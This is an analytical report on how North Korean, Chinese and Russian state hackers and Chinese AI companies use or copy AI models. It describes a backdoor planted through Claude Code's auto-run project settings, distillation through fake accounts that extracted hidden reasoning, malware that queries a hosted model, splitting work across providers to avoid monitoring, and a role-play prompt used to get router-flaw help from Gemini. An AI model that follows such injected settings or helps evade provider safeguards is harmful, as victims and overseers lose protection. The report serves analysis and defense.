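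The two findings are compatible. OpenAI asked whether its models had given hackers a new ability, while Microsoft described how fast a group could do things hackers already knew how to do. Microsoft also says that people still chose the targets and decided when to use the malware. In a podcast from Microsoft (2026), the analyst Greg Schlomer said North Korean hackers like to move quickly, try things and build on whatever works, and that AI suits this way of working.

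### A backdoor fetched by the victim's own assistant

UNC1069 broke into cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe and used the companies' own coding assistants against them, so it did not need an account with any AI provider. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on the group in November 2026 under a new name, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, confirms that the two names refer to the same hackers.

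According to Cornelißen's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026), the hackers posed as recruiters on job sites, using portraits that Google recognised as AI-generated. They invited people to online meetings on fake web pages, which reported a technical problem and offered a script to fix it. The script gave the hackers access to the computer of anyone who ran it.

The hackers then got into the companies' code repositories, where programmers keep shared source code. They changed the Claude Code settings there so that it downloaded a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder hidden access to a computer, when it started. Programmers who copied the code and opened it in Claude Code infected their own machines. The hackers also named some of their access credentials after Microsoft's Copilot assistant to attract less attention.

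The attack used a feature of Claude Code and did not need a flaw in it. As Cornelißen points out, Claude Code lets a team store its settings with a project, and the settings can include commands that run automatically. This is convenient for a team that trusts everyone who can edit the project, but it also lets an intruder with the same access run commands on every colleague's computer.

Anthropic's usual safeguards are of little use here. The victim is a genuine customer in a permitted country, so there is no hacker's account to ban. If the hackers used the automatic commands, as seems likely, Claude's training to refuse harmful requests couldn't help either, because those commands run without a request to the model.

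North Korean hackers used Claude as a route for delivering malware, though the title of one news story, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026), could suggest that they had asked it to attack somebody. Hackers have long hidden commands in files that programmers' tools run automatically. Coding assistants mainly give them more opportunity to do this, by adding another such tool to a great many computers.

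Reddy and Bureau of AI both call the group "suspected" North Korean, but Cornelißen writes that Google attributes it to North Korea. He adds that Google did not publish indicators of compromise for the backdoor, but other companies can still look at the settings. He recommends that teams limit who can change an assistant's settings and review those changes as carefully as changes to the program itself.

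AI played a more ordinary part in an earlier UNC1069 intrusion. Google found that the hackers took over a Telegram account and used it to invite the victim to a fake Zoom meeting, where the victim reportedly saw an AI-generated video. The hackers used the same trick, a script that supposedly fixed a problem, and then installed seven kinds of malware. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group had already noted that UNC1069 was moving from using AI for simple productivity tasks to using AI-made lures in real operations.

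### What AI changes for North Korea

North Korea has many trained hackers but few people who can pass for an American colleague in a meeting, and AI helps most with this shortage. Workers once needed good English, some knowledge of office manners and a quick answer to every question. They can now get a fair imitation of all three from a chatbot. Translation software already helped with the English, but it could not suggest what to say. PurpleDelta's workers still used Google Translate to prepare excuses for using their own devices and bank accounts.

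Hosted models also make up for a lack of hardware. Sanctions make it hard for North Korea to buy the chips that run a frontier model, but a worker with a laptop and an American account can use OpenAI's or Anthropic's chips. However, the provider can read the prompts and cut off the account, which may be one reason the North Korean group Kimsuky has also used models offline.

Experienced hackers have less to learn from a model, but they lack time. APT45's thousands of prompts suggest that a model can do long, repetitive research and leave the specialists to use the results. If AI also lets less skilled people hold the remote jobs, North Korea could move better programmers into hacking, but no one has shown that it does so.

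The money that AI has brought in is much harder to estimate. North Korean workers' wages don't measure it, because the scheme made money before they had chatbots. If a worker holds two jobs with the help of AI but could have held only one without it, only the second salary is a gain from AI. The helper who hosts the laptop or lends an identity will want a share of that salary.

No such comparison exists for real workers. OpenAI said it could not judge whether the operations it disrupted had succeeded, and Recorded Future counts applications and employers rather than wages. The ten or more employers it counted show that people who use AI heavily do get hired, but not how many of those jobs they would have got anyway, or how many others they lost by reading out a wrong answer.

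The same problem arises with stolen cryptocurrency. If UNC1069 emptied a company's accounts after infecting its programmers' computers through Claude Code, only part of the loss could be attributed to AI. The hackers already had access to the company's repositories when they changed the settings, and they might have found another way to reach the same computers.

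## Chinese AI companies' copying of American models

Chinese AI companies get access to Claude in much the same ways as hackers, through resellers, fake accounts and stolen keys, but they want its answers as training material. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven companies of copying Claude's abilities into their own models: Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi, MiniMax and SenseTime. Two days earlier the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had accused six companies of copying American models: StepFun and five of the companies on Anthropic's list.

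The companies behind these copying campaigns are businesses, not hacking units. The campaigns matter for state hacking because hackers could use a copied model without an American provider monitoring them.

### How distillation works

A developer starts with a large set of tasks, such as programming problems. It sends them to a strong model, called the teacher, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. It then trains a weaker model, the student, to produce similar answers to the same tasks. With enough varied examples, the student also improves at tasks that were not in the set. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions of them.

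The student model learns more if it can also imitate how the teacher reached an answer. Frontier models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they reply. This reasoning may contain a method that works on many problems, whereas the solution to a single maths problem is of little use elsewhere. Anthropic therefore shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, but it says several of the companies found ways to get the full text. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

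A company can also use the model it is copying to grade its own model's answers. Zhipu and Xiaomi both used Claude to judge answers, which helped them decide what to train their models on.

If the provider bans the accounts, the company still has the answers it saved, and the student model keeps what it has learned. Most of the provider's safeguards do not transfer to the student, because classifiers, account monitoring and bans run on the provider's own systems. The student might learn some of the teacher's refusals, but a developer collecting useful answers has good reason to discard those. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, went further in an April 2026 memo, writing that distillation lets companies deliberately strip out security measures.

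### The size of the campaigns

Anthropic gives totals for five of the seven companies. An exchange is one request and its answer. The daily averages assume that each campaign ran throughout the period.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
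| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

The totals are a poor measure of how much each company copied. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Moonshot saved some of its exchanges for training, but perhaps not all of them.

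Alibaba mainly wanted Claude's reasoning about programming and about long tasks that a model carries out as an agent. Anthropic says Alibaba used this reasoning to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen model. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the three companies apparently used the same resellers.

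The figures have risen quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of about 16 million exchanges between them. The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* lists just over 150,000 of these for DeepSeek, which made about 80 times as many in two weeks in July. Alibaba's total was also far above the 28.8 million exchanges Anthropic reported to Congress in June. The campaigns may have grown this fast, but Anthropic may also have got better at tracing accounts to their owners.

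MiniMax and SenseTime could collect Claude's answers without asking the questions themselves. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations from data vendors, and a ban doesn't affect records that are already for sale. According to Anthropic, MiniMax ran a reselling business through a shell company. The business offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that its purpose was to harvest customers' exchanges. That inference is reasonable, but a reseller in China might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can easily get them elsewhere.

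### Why counting requests is not enough

Some of these campaigns would have been easy to catch by looking for accounts that sent an enormous number of requests, but others would have been nearly impossible to catch that way.

Over one ten-day period, Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is about 30,000 a day, or roughly six per account. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from some 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

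A provider that investigated every account sending more than 500 requests a day would find the typical Alibaba account, along with some honest programmers whose agents send a new request at every step. It would miss the typical Moonshot account, which sends no more requests than a person asking a few questions. Lowering the limit to five would catch that account too, but the provider would also have to investigate a large share of its ordinary customers.

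A limit on volume makes copying more expensive. If each of its accounts had sent requests at the same rate as Moonshot's, Alibaba would have needed about half a million accounts to send 3 million requests a day, well over a hundred times the number of accounts it used. That many would be hard to get, even from resellers who supply accounts in bulk.

A few accounts may have been much busier than average. Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day over three months, eight times the rate in the ten-day sample, so it must have had other accounts or much busier periods. Xiaomi's campaign looks more like the sample, with about 13 requests per account per day.

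Providers can catch the quiet accounts only by comparing them with one another. Thousands of accounts that each look normal may share payment details or proxies, or become active at the same moment. Alibaba also added the same fixed text to each request, which is easy to search for once someone notices it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the three agencies advise providers to look for such patterns, and for new accounts that reach their usage limits immediately.

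The agencies also suggest giving suspected copiers worse answers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that honest customers who came under suspicion would also get worse answers, with no way of knowing. Heavy users would be most at risk if providers relied on volume of use to identify copiers.

### Customers who used Claude without knowing it

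The requests in Moonshot's ten-day sample came from its own customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded their requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. This gave Moonshot realistic tasks with good answers to train on. It also made the traffic hard to recognise, because thousands of real people were asking about different things.

DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers who used its models through outside coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, but saved their conversations and later ran them through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of one model partly to collect such conversations, because most of the traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending.

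Some of these customers would have had good reason to avoid an American provider. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities, to find out whether the person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic received requests through DeepSeek from an IT operator handling data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry. These requests included working credentials for a Russian government database. It also received the work of engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police force.

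None of these people was hacking anyone, and none had to get around Anthropic's restrictions, because Moonshot and DeepSeek had already done so. Most of Moonshot's accounts appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. Checking the account holder would have revealed nothing about a military user in China. Anthropic could identify such a user only from the requests.

Anthropic has not published those requests, so outsiders can't judge whether it identified the users correctly. China's internet regulator opened an investigation into the matter, which The Information first reported on 22 September in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that the regulator summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose staff it questioned, and had not yet decided on any penalty.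 The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026) that officials feared sensitive military, police and company data had reached the Americans.

The investigation doesn't confirm Anthropic's account, but the regulator can demand the companies' records, which should show where they sent their customers' requests. Its findings, if published, would be the first evidence about the relaying that did not come from an American source.

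### What connects the companies to state hackers

Copying American models helps state hackers only if it makes a model better at hacking, the hackers use that model, and they can do more with it than with the other models they could get.

The Zhipu case is the best evidence that a company copied hacking skill on purpose. Before Zhipu released its GLM 5.3 model, its researchers used public collections of software flaws to create capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic says they then used another American company's top model to solve the challenges and collected its answers. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the solutions. They had first tried Fable, Anthropic's strongest publicly available model, but gave up on it because of its safeguards.

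Zhipu may have had an ordinary commercial motive. A model that can find software flaws is useful to the programmers fixing them, and American companies sell models with the same skill. Anthropic does not say how much the copied answers improved GLM 5.3.

A company might copy hacking ability without trying to. Anthropic says its research found that a student model can help with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even when the teacher model's answers contain little about either subject. This is plausible for hacking, which depends largely on programming and sustained reasoning, two of the skills the companies wanted most. But Anthropic's report doesn't include scores or describe the experiments, so nobody can repeat them from the report alone.

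To test fairly whether copying a frontier model improves hacking ability, researchers would train one copy of an open-weight model on the frontier model's answers and an identical copy on similar material from elsewhere, then give both the same hacking exercises. A good score for GLM or Qwen on a public test can't show whether copying helped, because the score also reflects everything the model learned from other sources.

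State hackers have used Chinese models. APT28's malware was getting commands from one of Alibaba's Qwen models in June 2025. But the agencies date Alibaba's copying of Claude and GPT-5 to late 2025, and the campaign Anthropic describes came later still, so these campaigns did not contribute to whatever APT28 gained from Qwen.

The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the work. The government could have known about the copying and welcomed it without having asked for it. It could also benefit later without having been involved.

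There is some evidence that the Chinese state benefits from this copying. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reviewed dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. It reports that China's military and public security bodies use models built partly by distilling Western ones, and warns that such models may lack the originals' safeguards. This evidence is more useful than most because other researchers can read the papers. However, military uses of AI include much besides hacking, such as translation and logistics.

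Capital Brief reports that an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, beyond making its models freely available. If true, this would connect one of the accused companies with the people who might use its models for spying. But the official's word alone doesn't establish this, and a company can support an intelligence service without helping its hackers.

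None of this evidence connects a break-in to an ability copied from an American model. Hackers wouldn't need ties to the accused companies to use such an ability, because several of those companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download.

### Replies and other witnesses

TechInformed reported that none of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly, and none of the six named by the agencies answered requests for comment in September. Stan found no public comment from DeepSeek or Moonshot on the Chinese investigation.

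The day after the agencies' warning, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded. She said that China's progress came from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*.

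The commerce ministry is right about the method, and Anthropic and the agencies agree. But they object to companies using thousands of fake accounts to copy a competitor's model without permission, and the ministry's reply doesn't address those accounts.

In June the *Global Times* also quoted Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" that others were climbing. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) identifies him as a former dean of SenseTime's research institute. Anthropic accused SenseTime itself three months later, so Tian was not entirely disinterested.

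Anthropic has a commercial interest in making these accusations. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is winning customers in the United States, where some see Chinese models as cheaper alternatives to American ones. A customer who believes that Kimi is a stolen copy, or that Moonshot passes conversations to strangers, may prefer to pay Anthropic. But Anthropic's report also revealed an embarrassing weakness, since its competitors had made well over 100 million exchanges with a product they were not allowed to use.

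Other American companies have made similar complaints. Just Security, a website on law and security policy, reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group has documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. The agencies say the six companies together copied versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business.

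These providers are unlikely to have all made up the same behaviour, although they share an interest in keeping Chinese competitors out. The agencies are only a partly independent source, because they cite AI companies' disclosures about networks of fake accounts. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies' warning was part of a wider White House policy against distillation.

The accounts also differ on which Anthropic model Moonshot copied. In July, Kratsios said that it had copied Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The agencies repeated this in September and said that Moonshot had used Fable's answers to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic, which has the logs, says that the vast majority of the requests in its ten-day sample went to Opus, a less capable model, and its account of Moonshot does not mention Fable. Moonshot may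 have sent some of the remaining requests to Fable, or the government may have other evidence, but Anthropic's report doesn't confirm the claim.

### Is the copying illegal?

Lichtenberg (2026) places the dispute in a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The campaigns include both. Paying with a stolen card is fraud, whatever the buyer does with the answers. But Anthropic says resellers create most of the accounts, and it has not published evidence that the AI companies' managers knew how any particular account was paid for.

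Training on an American model's answers breaks the provider's terms of use. It is less clear whether the provider can also claim that something it owns was stolen, since it still has its model and the customer has received only text. The security risk is the same either way, because a copied model with weak safeguards is equally useful to a hacker.

### How much of China's progress comes from copying

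The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They also dispute DeepSeek's best-known achievement, training its V3 model for a reported $5.6 million. They say the figure leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek took from American models.

The details they give support only part of this. SecureWorld reports that they accuse DeepSeek of using copied answers to train V3 and R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025. But most of the American models they list as targets, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after the original V3 and R1. These models could have helped DeepSeek with later versions, but its early success must have come more from older GPT models or its own work.

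Researchers raised a similar objection in July after the White House accused Moonshot of IP theft. According to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), they said the accusation lacked evidence, and some pointed to technical innovations in Kimi K3. Anthropic has since published much more about Moonshot's methods, which partly answers the complaint about evidence. The innovations are still a reason to doubt that copying explains everything. A company also needs a capable model of its own before it can gain much from copying another, and building one takes chips, data and good engineers.

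Kratsios wrote in April that distilled models fall short of the originals' full abilities. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he also argued that their abilities may not hold up as providers get better at stopping distillation. This suggests a rough test of the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. If they are right, Chinese companies should fall further behind whenever American providers manage to cut them off.

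The providers may never block the copying for long enough to learn what effect that would have. The agencies say MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) expects the United States to fail to stop the copying.

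## Open-weight and locally run models

Even if American providers shut out every user in China, Russia and North Korea, hackers there could still download an open-weight model. A Russian group used one against Ukraine in 2025, in a very simple way. A year later, a North Korean group was collecting software for running such models on its own machines. Whether the American companies' bans matter depends on how good the alternatives are and whether the hackers prefer them.

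### PROMPTSTEAL, or LAMEHUG

The Russian group was APT28. Google calls its malware PROMPTSTEAL, while CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, calls it LAMEHUG. Google's analysts identified it in June 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), CERT-UA found it after receiving reports on 10 July about suspicious emails to government bodies, sent from hijacked accounts by people posing as ministry officials. CyberInsider describes the targets as Ukraine's national security and defence sector.

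The malware posed as an AI image generator. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the malware guided the user through making pictures while it sent requests to a Qwen model on Hugging Face in the background. The model returned Windows commands for collecting details about the computer and its network and copying documents into one folder. The malware ran these commands and sent the results to the hackers.

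The model contributed a few lines that a competent system administrator could have written in minutes. The hackers had already decided what to steal and had written the requests into the malware. The malware ran the model's answers without checking them, so it would have run wrong commands too. If Hugging Face had cancelled the access tokens, the malware would have had no commands to run. Ordinary malware avoids both problems because it carries its own commands.

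The hackers probably wanted to hide the commands from security products, which won't find them by scanning the file. The model may also word the commands differently each time. But the file does contain the requests, so investigators could read in plain language what the malware was for. SecuriTricks' *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (2025) describes the attack as an apparent proof of concept. Newer versions were better disguised and contacted the hackers' server in a different way, so APT28 seems to have thought the idea worth pursuing. Google does not say how many computers the malware infected or what it stole.

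CERT-UA blamed APT28 with medium confidence but, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025), did not give its reasons. Google names APT28 without qualification and doesn't give its reasons either.

This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. For stopping an attack, where a model runs matters more than which country it comes from. This model was Chinese, but Hugging Face is based in New York, so an American company could still have cut the hackers off. Google did cut off the unknown developers of PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program from the same month that asked Gemini for new code to help it evade antivirus software.

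### What Kimsuky installed and what it used

Kimsuky is an espionage group that the US Treasury sanctioned in 2023, saying the North Korean government controlled it. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians published findings from a months-long examination of a server the group used to control its malware. The hackers also developed and tested their own programs on the server, so its logs recorded a good deal of their work.

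Genians found traces of three programs for running AI models on one's own computer. One had left files that it creates when first started, so the hackers had at least opened it. Another contained a database that appears only after a user sets up document search, which finds relevant passages in a collection of files and gives them to the model to use in its answers. This would be very useful to spies who have stolen more email than they can read.

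The database shows that the hackers configured the feature, but not that they used it to search stolen mail. Genians does not say which documents were in the collection, what the hackers asked or which model generated the answers.

Other finds were further from practical use. The hackers had speech recognition software and a Korean tutorial for it, which could help them transcribe stolen recordings, but Genians reports no transcripts. They had also saved web pages about machine learning and collected ready-made components for adding AI models and agents to their own programs. Genians found no sign that they had trained a model and concludes that they were still learning how to use existing ones in their attacks.

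The clearest evidence of use is for a hosted American model. Keystrokes and copied text in the logs show one of the hackers typing a question in Korean about Microsoft's security software, translating it with Google Translate and pasting the English into ChatGPT. The hackers also worked on documents and test data in Cursor, an AI coding tool.

They appear to have used AI for decoy documents too. Two English-language decoys were created 13 days apart in March 2026, both within a minute of 5 a.m., which suggests that a program produced them on a schedule. Genians does not say which model wrote the text.

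The evidence of a North Korean link is fairly strong. The hackers used North Korean spellings and kept them even when correcting their typing. They also disguised files the same way as in an earlier campaign that Genians had attributed to Kimsuky. Genians published file fingerprints and server addresses, but outsiders can't inspect the logs. *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says*, a Reuters story published by KSL, notes that the findings could not be independently verified. Genians also promotes its own security product in the report.

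So Kimsuky was adding local models while still using American ones. It may have wanted them for different jobs. OpenAI would learn little from a general question about Microsoft's software, but a search through a diplomat's stolen mail would reveal the victim. Genians likewise thinks state hackers find local models attractive because the conversations never reach an outside company.

### How far open-weight models trail

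The most useful measurements come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gives open-weight and closed models the same hacking exercises, matches each open model with the closed one that did about as well, and compares their release dates. It estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

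Some of the exercises are short tasks that test a single skill. Others are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that the institute thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index of hacking ability to make a similar comparison for the research organisation Epoch AI. The table gives his result for GLM-5.3 and the institute's results for the other models.

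| Open-weight model | Released | Closed model or level it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), on short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), on cyber ranges | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | best closed models on Epoch AI's index | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), on new cyber ranges | about 4 months |

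A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest advances the institute had ever measured. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), tested it on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

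The most serious outcome in this test is an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never produced one, while the best American models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached an average of step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone gave it initial access.

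Part of this gap closed within weeks. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, and ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that it scored 54.4% on the same test. This launch figure may not be strictly comparable with CAISI's results, because testers can get different scores by giving a model more time or better tools.

Open-weight models seem to be weakest at long operations. The AI security company Irregular, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, judged that Kimi K3 lagged more in keeping a long attack on course and recovering from setbacks than in its knowledge of hacking. In October, GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*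 (2026). Counting an attack as completed after one success is generous, because a model can retry after failing in a simulation, but a failed attempt on a real network may alert the defenders.

Hackers can also do a lot of damage without a long operation. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model identified the flaws and built attacks that compromised six recent releases of the browser. An attacker could have stolen files and saved passwords from anyone who opened a malicious page, without the victim clicking on anything.

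The latest results, published on 8 December, are in the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. With so few attempts, these differences don't show that either model is better.

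Neither model completed the institute's hardest range, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already done so. The American lead is therefore about as long as it was in July, but the best model anyone can download is now much more dangerous. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the best current closed models in 2027.

None of the ranges had people defending the network, and the institute warns that success on them does not necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network. The ranges are better for comparing models than for predicting real attacks.

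The comparisons also overstate the advantage a hacker gets from an American model. CAISI switched off the American providers' additional safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but a hacker with a fake account still faces them. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the institute's tasks. For work that Claude or ChatGPT would block, a hacker may already be better off with an open-weight model that is a few months behind.

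### What it takes to run one

The Qwen model that APT28 used has 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 16 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a high-end gaming graphics card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026). With the same compression, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and need at least 18 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Running the model would take additional memory.

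A Chinese intelligence agency or a large security company could presumably get such machines, but a small group of students or North Korean hackers working from ordinary computers would find it much harder. The programs Genians found can run on a desktop computer, but only with models small enough to fit. If Kimsuky had nothing more powerful than a desktop, its local models would have been far weaker than ChatGPT, which may help explain why it used both.

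Renting a model is much easier. The AI Security Institute estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on a cyber range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. A state can easily afford this, but the hacker again has to trust a company that can see the requests. Hackers can avoid both the expense and the outside company by running a model on a victim's machines, as Google suspects UNC6508 of doing.

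### Will China's hackers switch?

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated exploits by itself. In June 2026, Uren (2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot, because attackers would soon have something similar anyway. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 two months later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that it too can build complete exploits by itself and significantly increases what malicious hackers can do. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but their assessment fits the independent test results.

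A Chinese state hacker who uses a domestic model does not need a reseller, a false identity or a cover story about a hacking competition, and nobody in the United States can ban the account or read the list of targets. A downloaded model also keeps working the same way for as long as the hacker wants, whereas a provider can tighten a hosted model's safeguards at any time.

Chinese security specialists are already using domestic models to look for software flaws. ChinaTechNews reports that Zhipu tested GLM-5.3 with university researchers and several security companies, including QiAnXin, and found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. More than 1,000 were of medium or high risk, and some were in Android, Windows and macOS. The article presents this as defensive work, and it may well have been, but a spy could use the same method to look for zero-days.

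A Chinese chatbot is not necessarily private, though. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic could have read the prompts of a hacker who chose a Chinese service to avoid American companies. To be sure of avoiding this, hackers would have to run the model on machines they control.

The opposing evidence is that Chinese hackers still go to a lot of trouble to use American models. In November 2025, when capable Chinese models were already free to download, Google Threat Intelligence Group still found Chinese and North Korean state-sponsored hackers using Gemini for every stage of their operations. UNC5673, which Google described in May 2026, would have had little need for its pool of American accounts if a domestic model had been good enough. GTG-10007, the group in Changsha, used Claude to look for zero-days, a task where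 a few months' lead may matter a lot.

These cases show that some Chinese hackers still want American models, but not what share of them do, because American providers see only the hackers who use their services. If a group switched to a copy of GLM on its own servers, it would disappear from the providers' reports, and the providers would not know whether it had switched, stopped or learned to hide better.

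Most of the published cases are also too old to settle the question. GTG-1002 was using Claude in September 2025, when open-weight models were further behind. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's files only in November. Even a large move to these models would probably not have shown up in public reports yet. Evidence of one is likely to come from victims' computers or from servers like the one Genians examined.

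For now, barring hackers from the best American models seems to delay them more than stop them. The delay has some value. Selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, before attackers had a comparable model. But finding a flaw early only helps defenders if they fix it before open-weight models catch up.

### Several models at once

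Hackers can use American and Chinese models together, and can combine hosted models with local ones. The exploit_agent system, for example, was connected to both hosted and local models. One of the programs on Kimsuky's server can manage local models alongside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The group had also collected a component that lets a program send requests to different models in the same way, so its programmers could switch models with very few changes.

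Each provider then sees only part of the work. A hacker could ask ChatGPT to explain an error in some code, which looks like any programmer's question, and give an open-weight model the part that ChatGPT would refuse. OpenAI would have a record of only the harmless question, and nobody outside the group would have one of the rest. Genians does not report that Kimsuky divided its work this way, but a single provider would be unlikely to notice if it did.

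This also limits what a provider can conclude from its own logs. OpenAI found no sign that ChatGPT had produced the malware used against diplomatic missions in South Korea, but the hackers could have had help from another company's model or from one on their own machines. Banning the accounts would have left those models available.

Providers can piece together some of what hackers do with AI by sharing information, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they helped Microsoft investigate the hotel attacks. But no provider has records of a model running on the hackers' own computer. Genians saw more than any provider could because it examined the hackers' server, which held traces of the ChatGPT question, the coding tool and the local models.

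## How well safeguards and identity checks hold

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC2814 had used a simple trick on Gemini, telling it to act as a security expert before asking for help finding flaws in the software of routers and other devices. Google discusses UNC2814 alongside hackers linked to China and North Korea.

People who test such devices for a living ask for the same help, and Gemini had no way to check who was asking. Google does not report that UNC2814 found a usable flaw this way. The case still shows why hacking is harder to police than many other kinds of misuse. Many people look for software flaws in order to fix them, but few have an honest reason to ask how to make a nerve agent.

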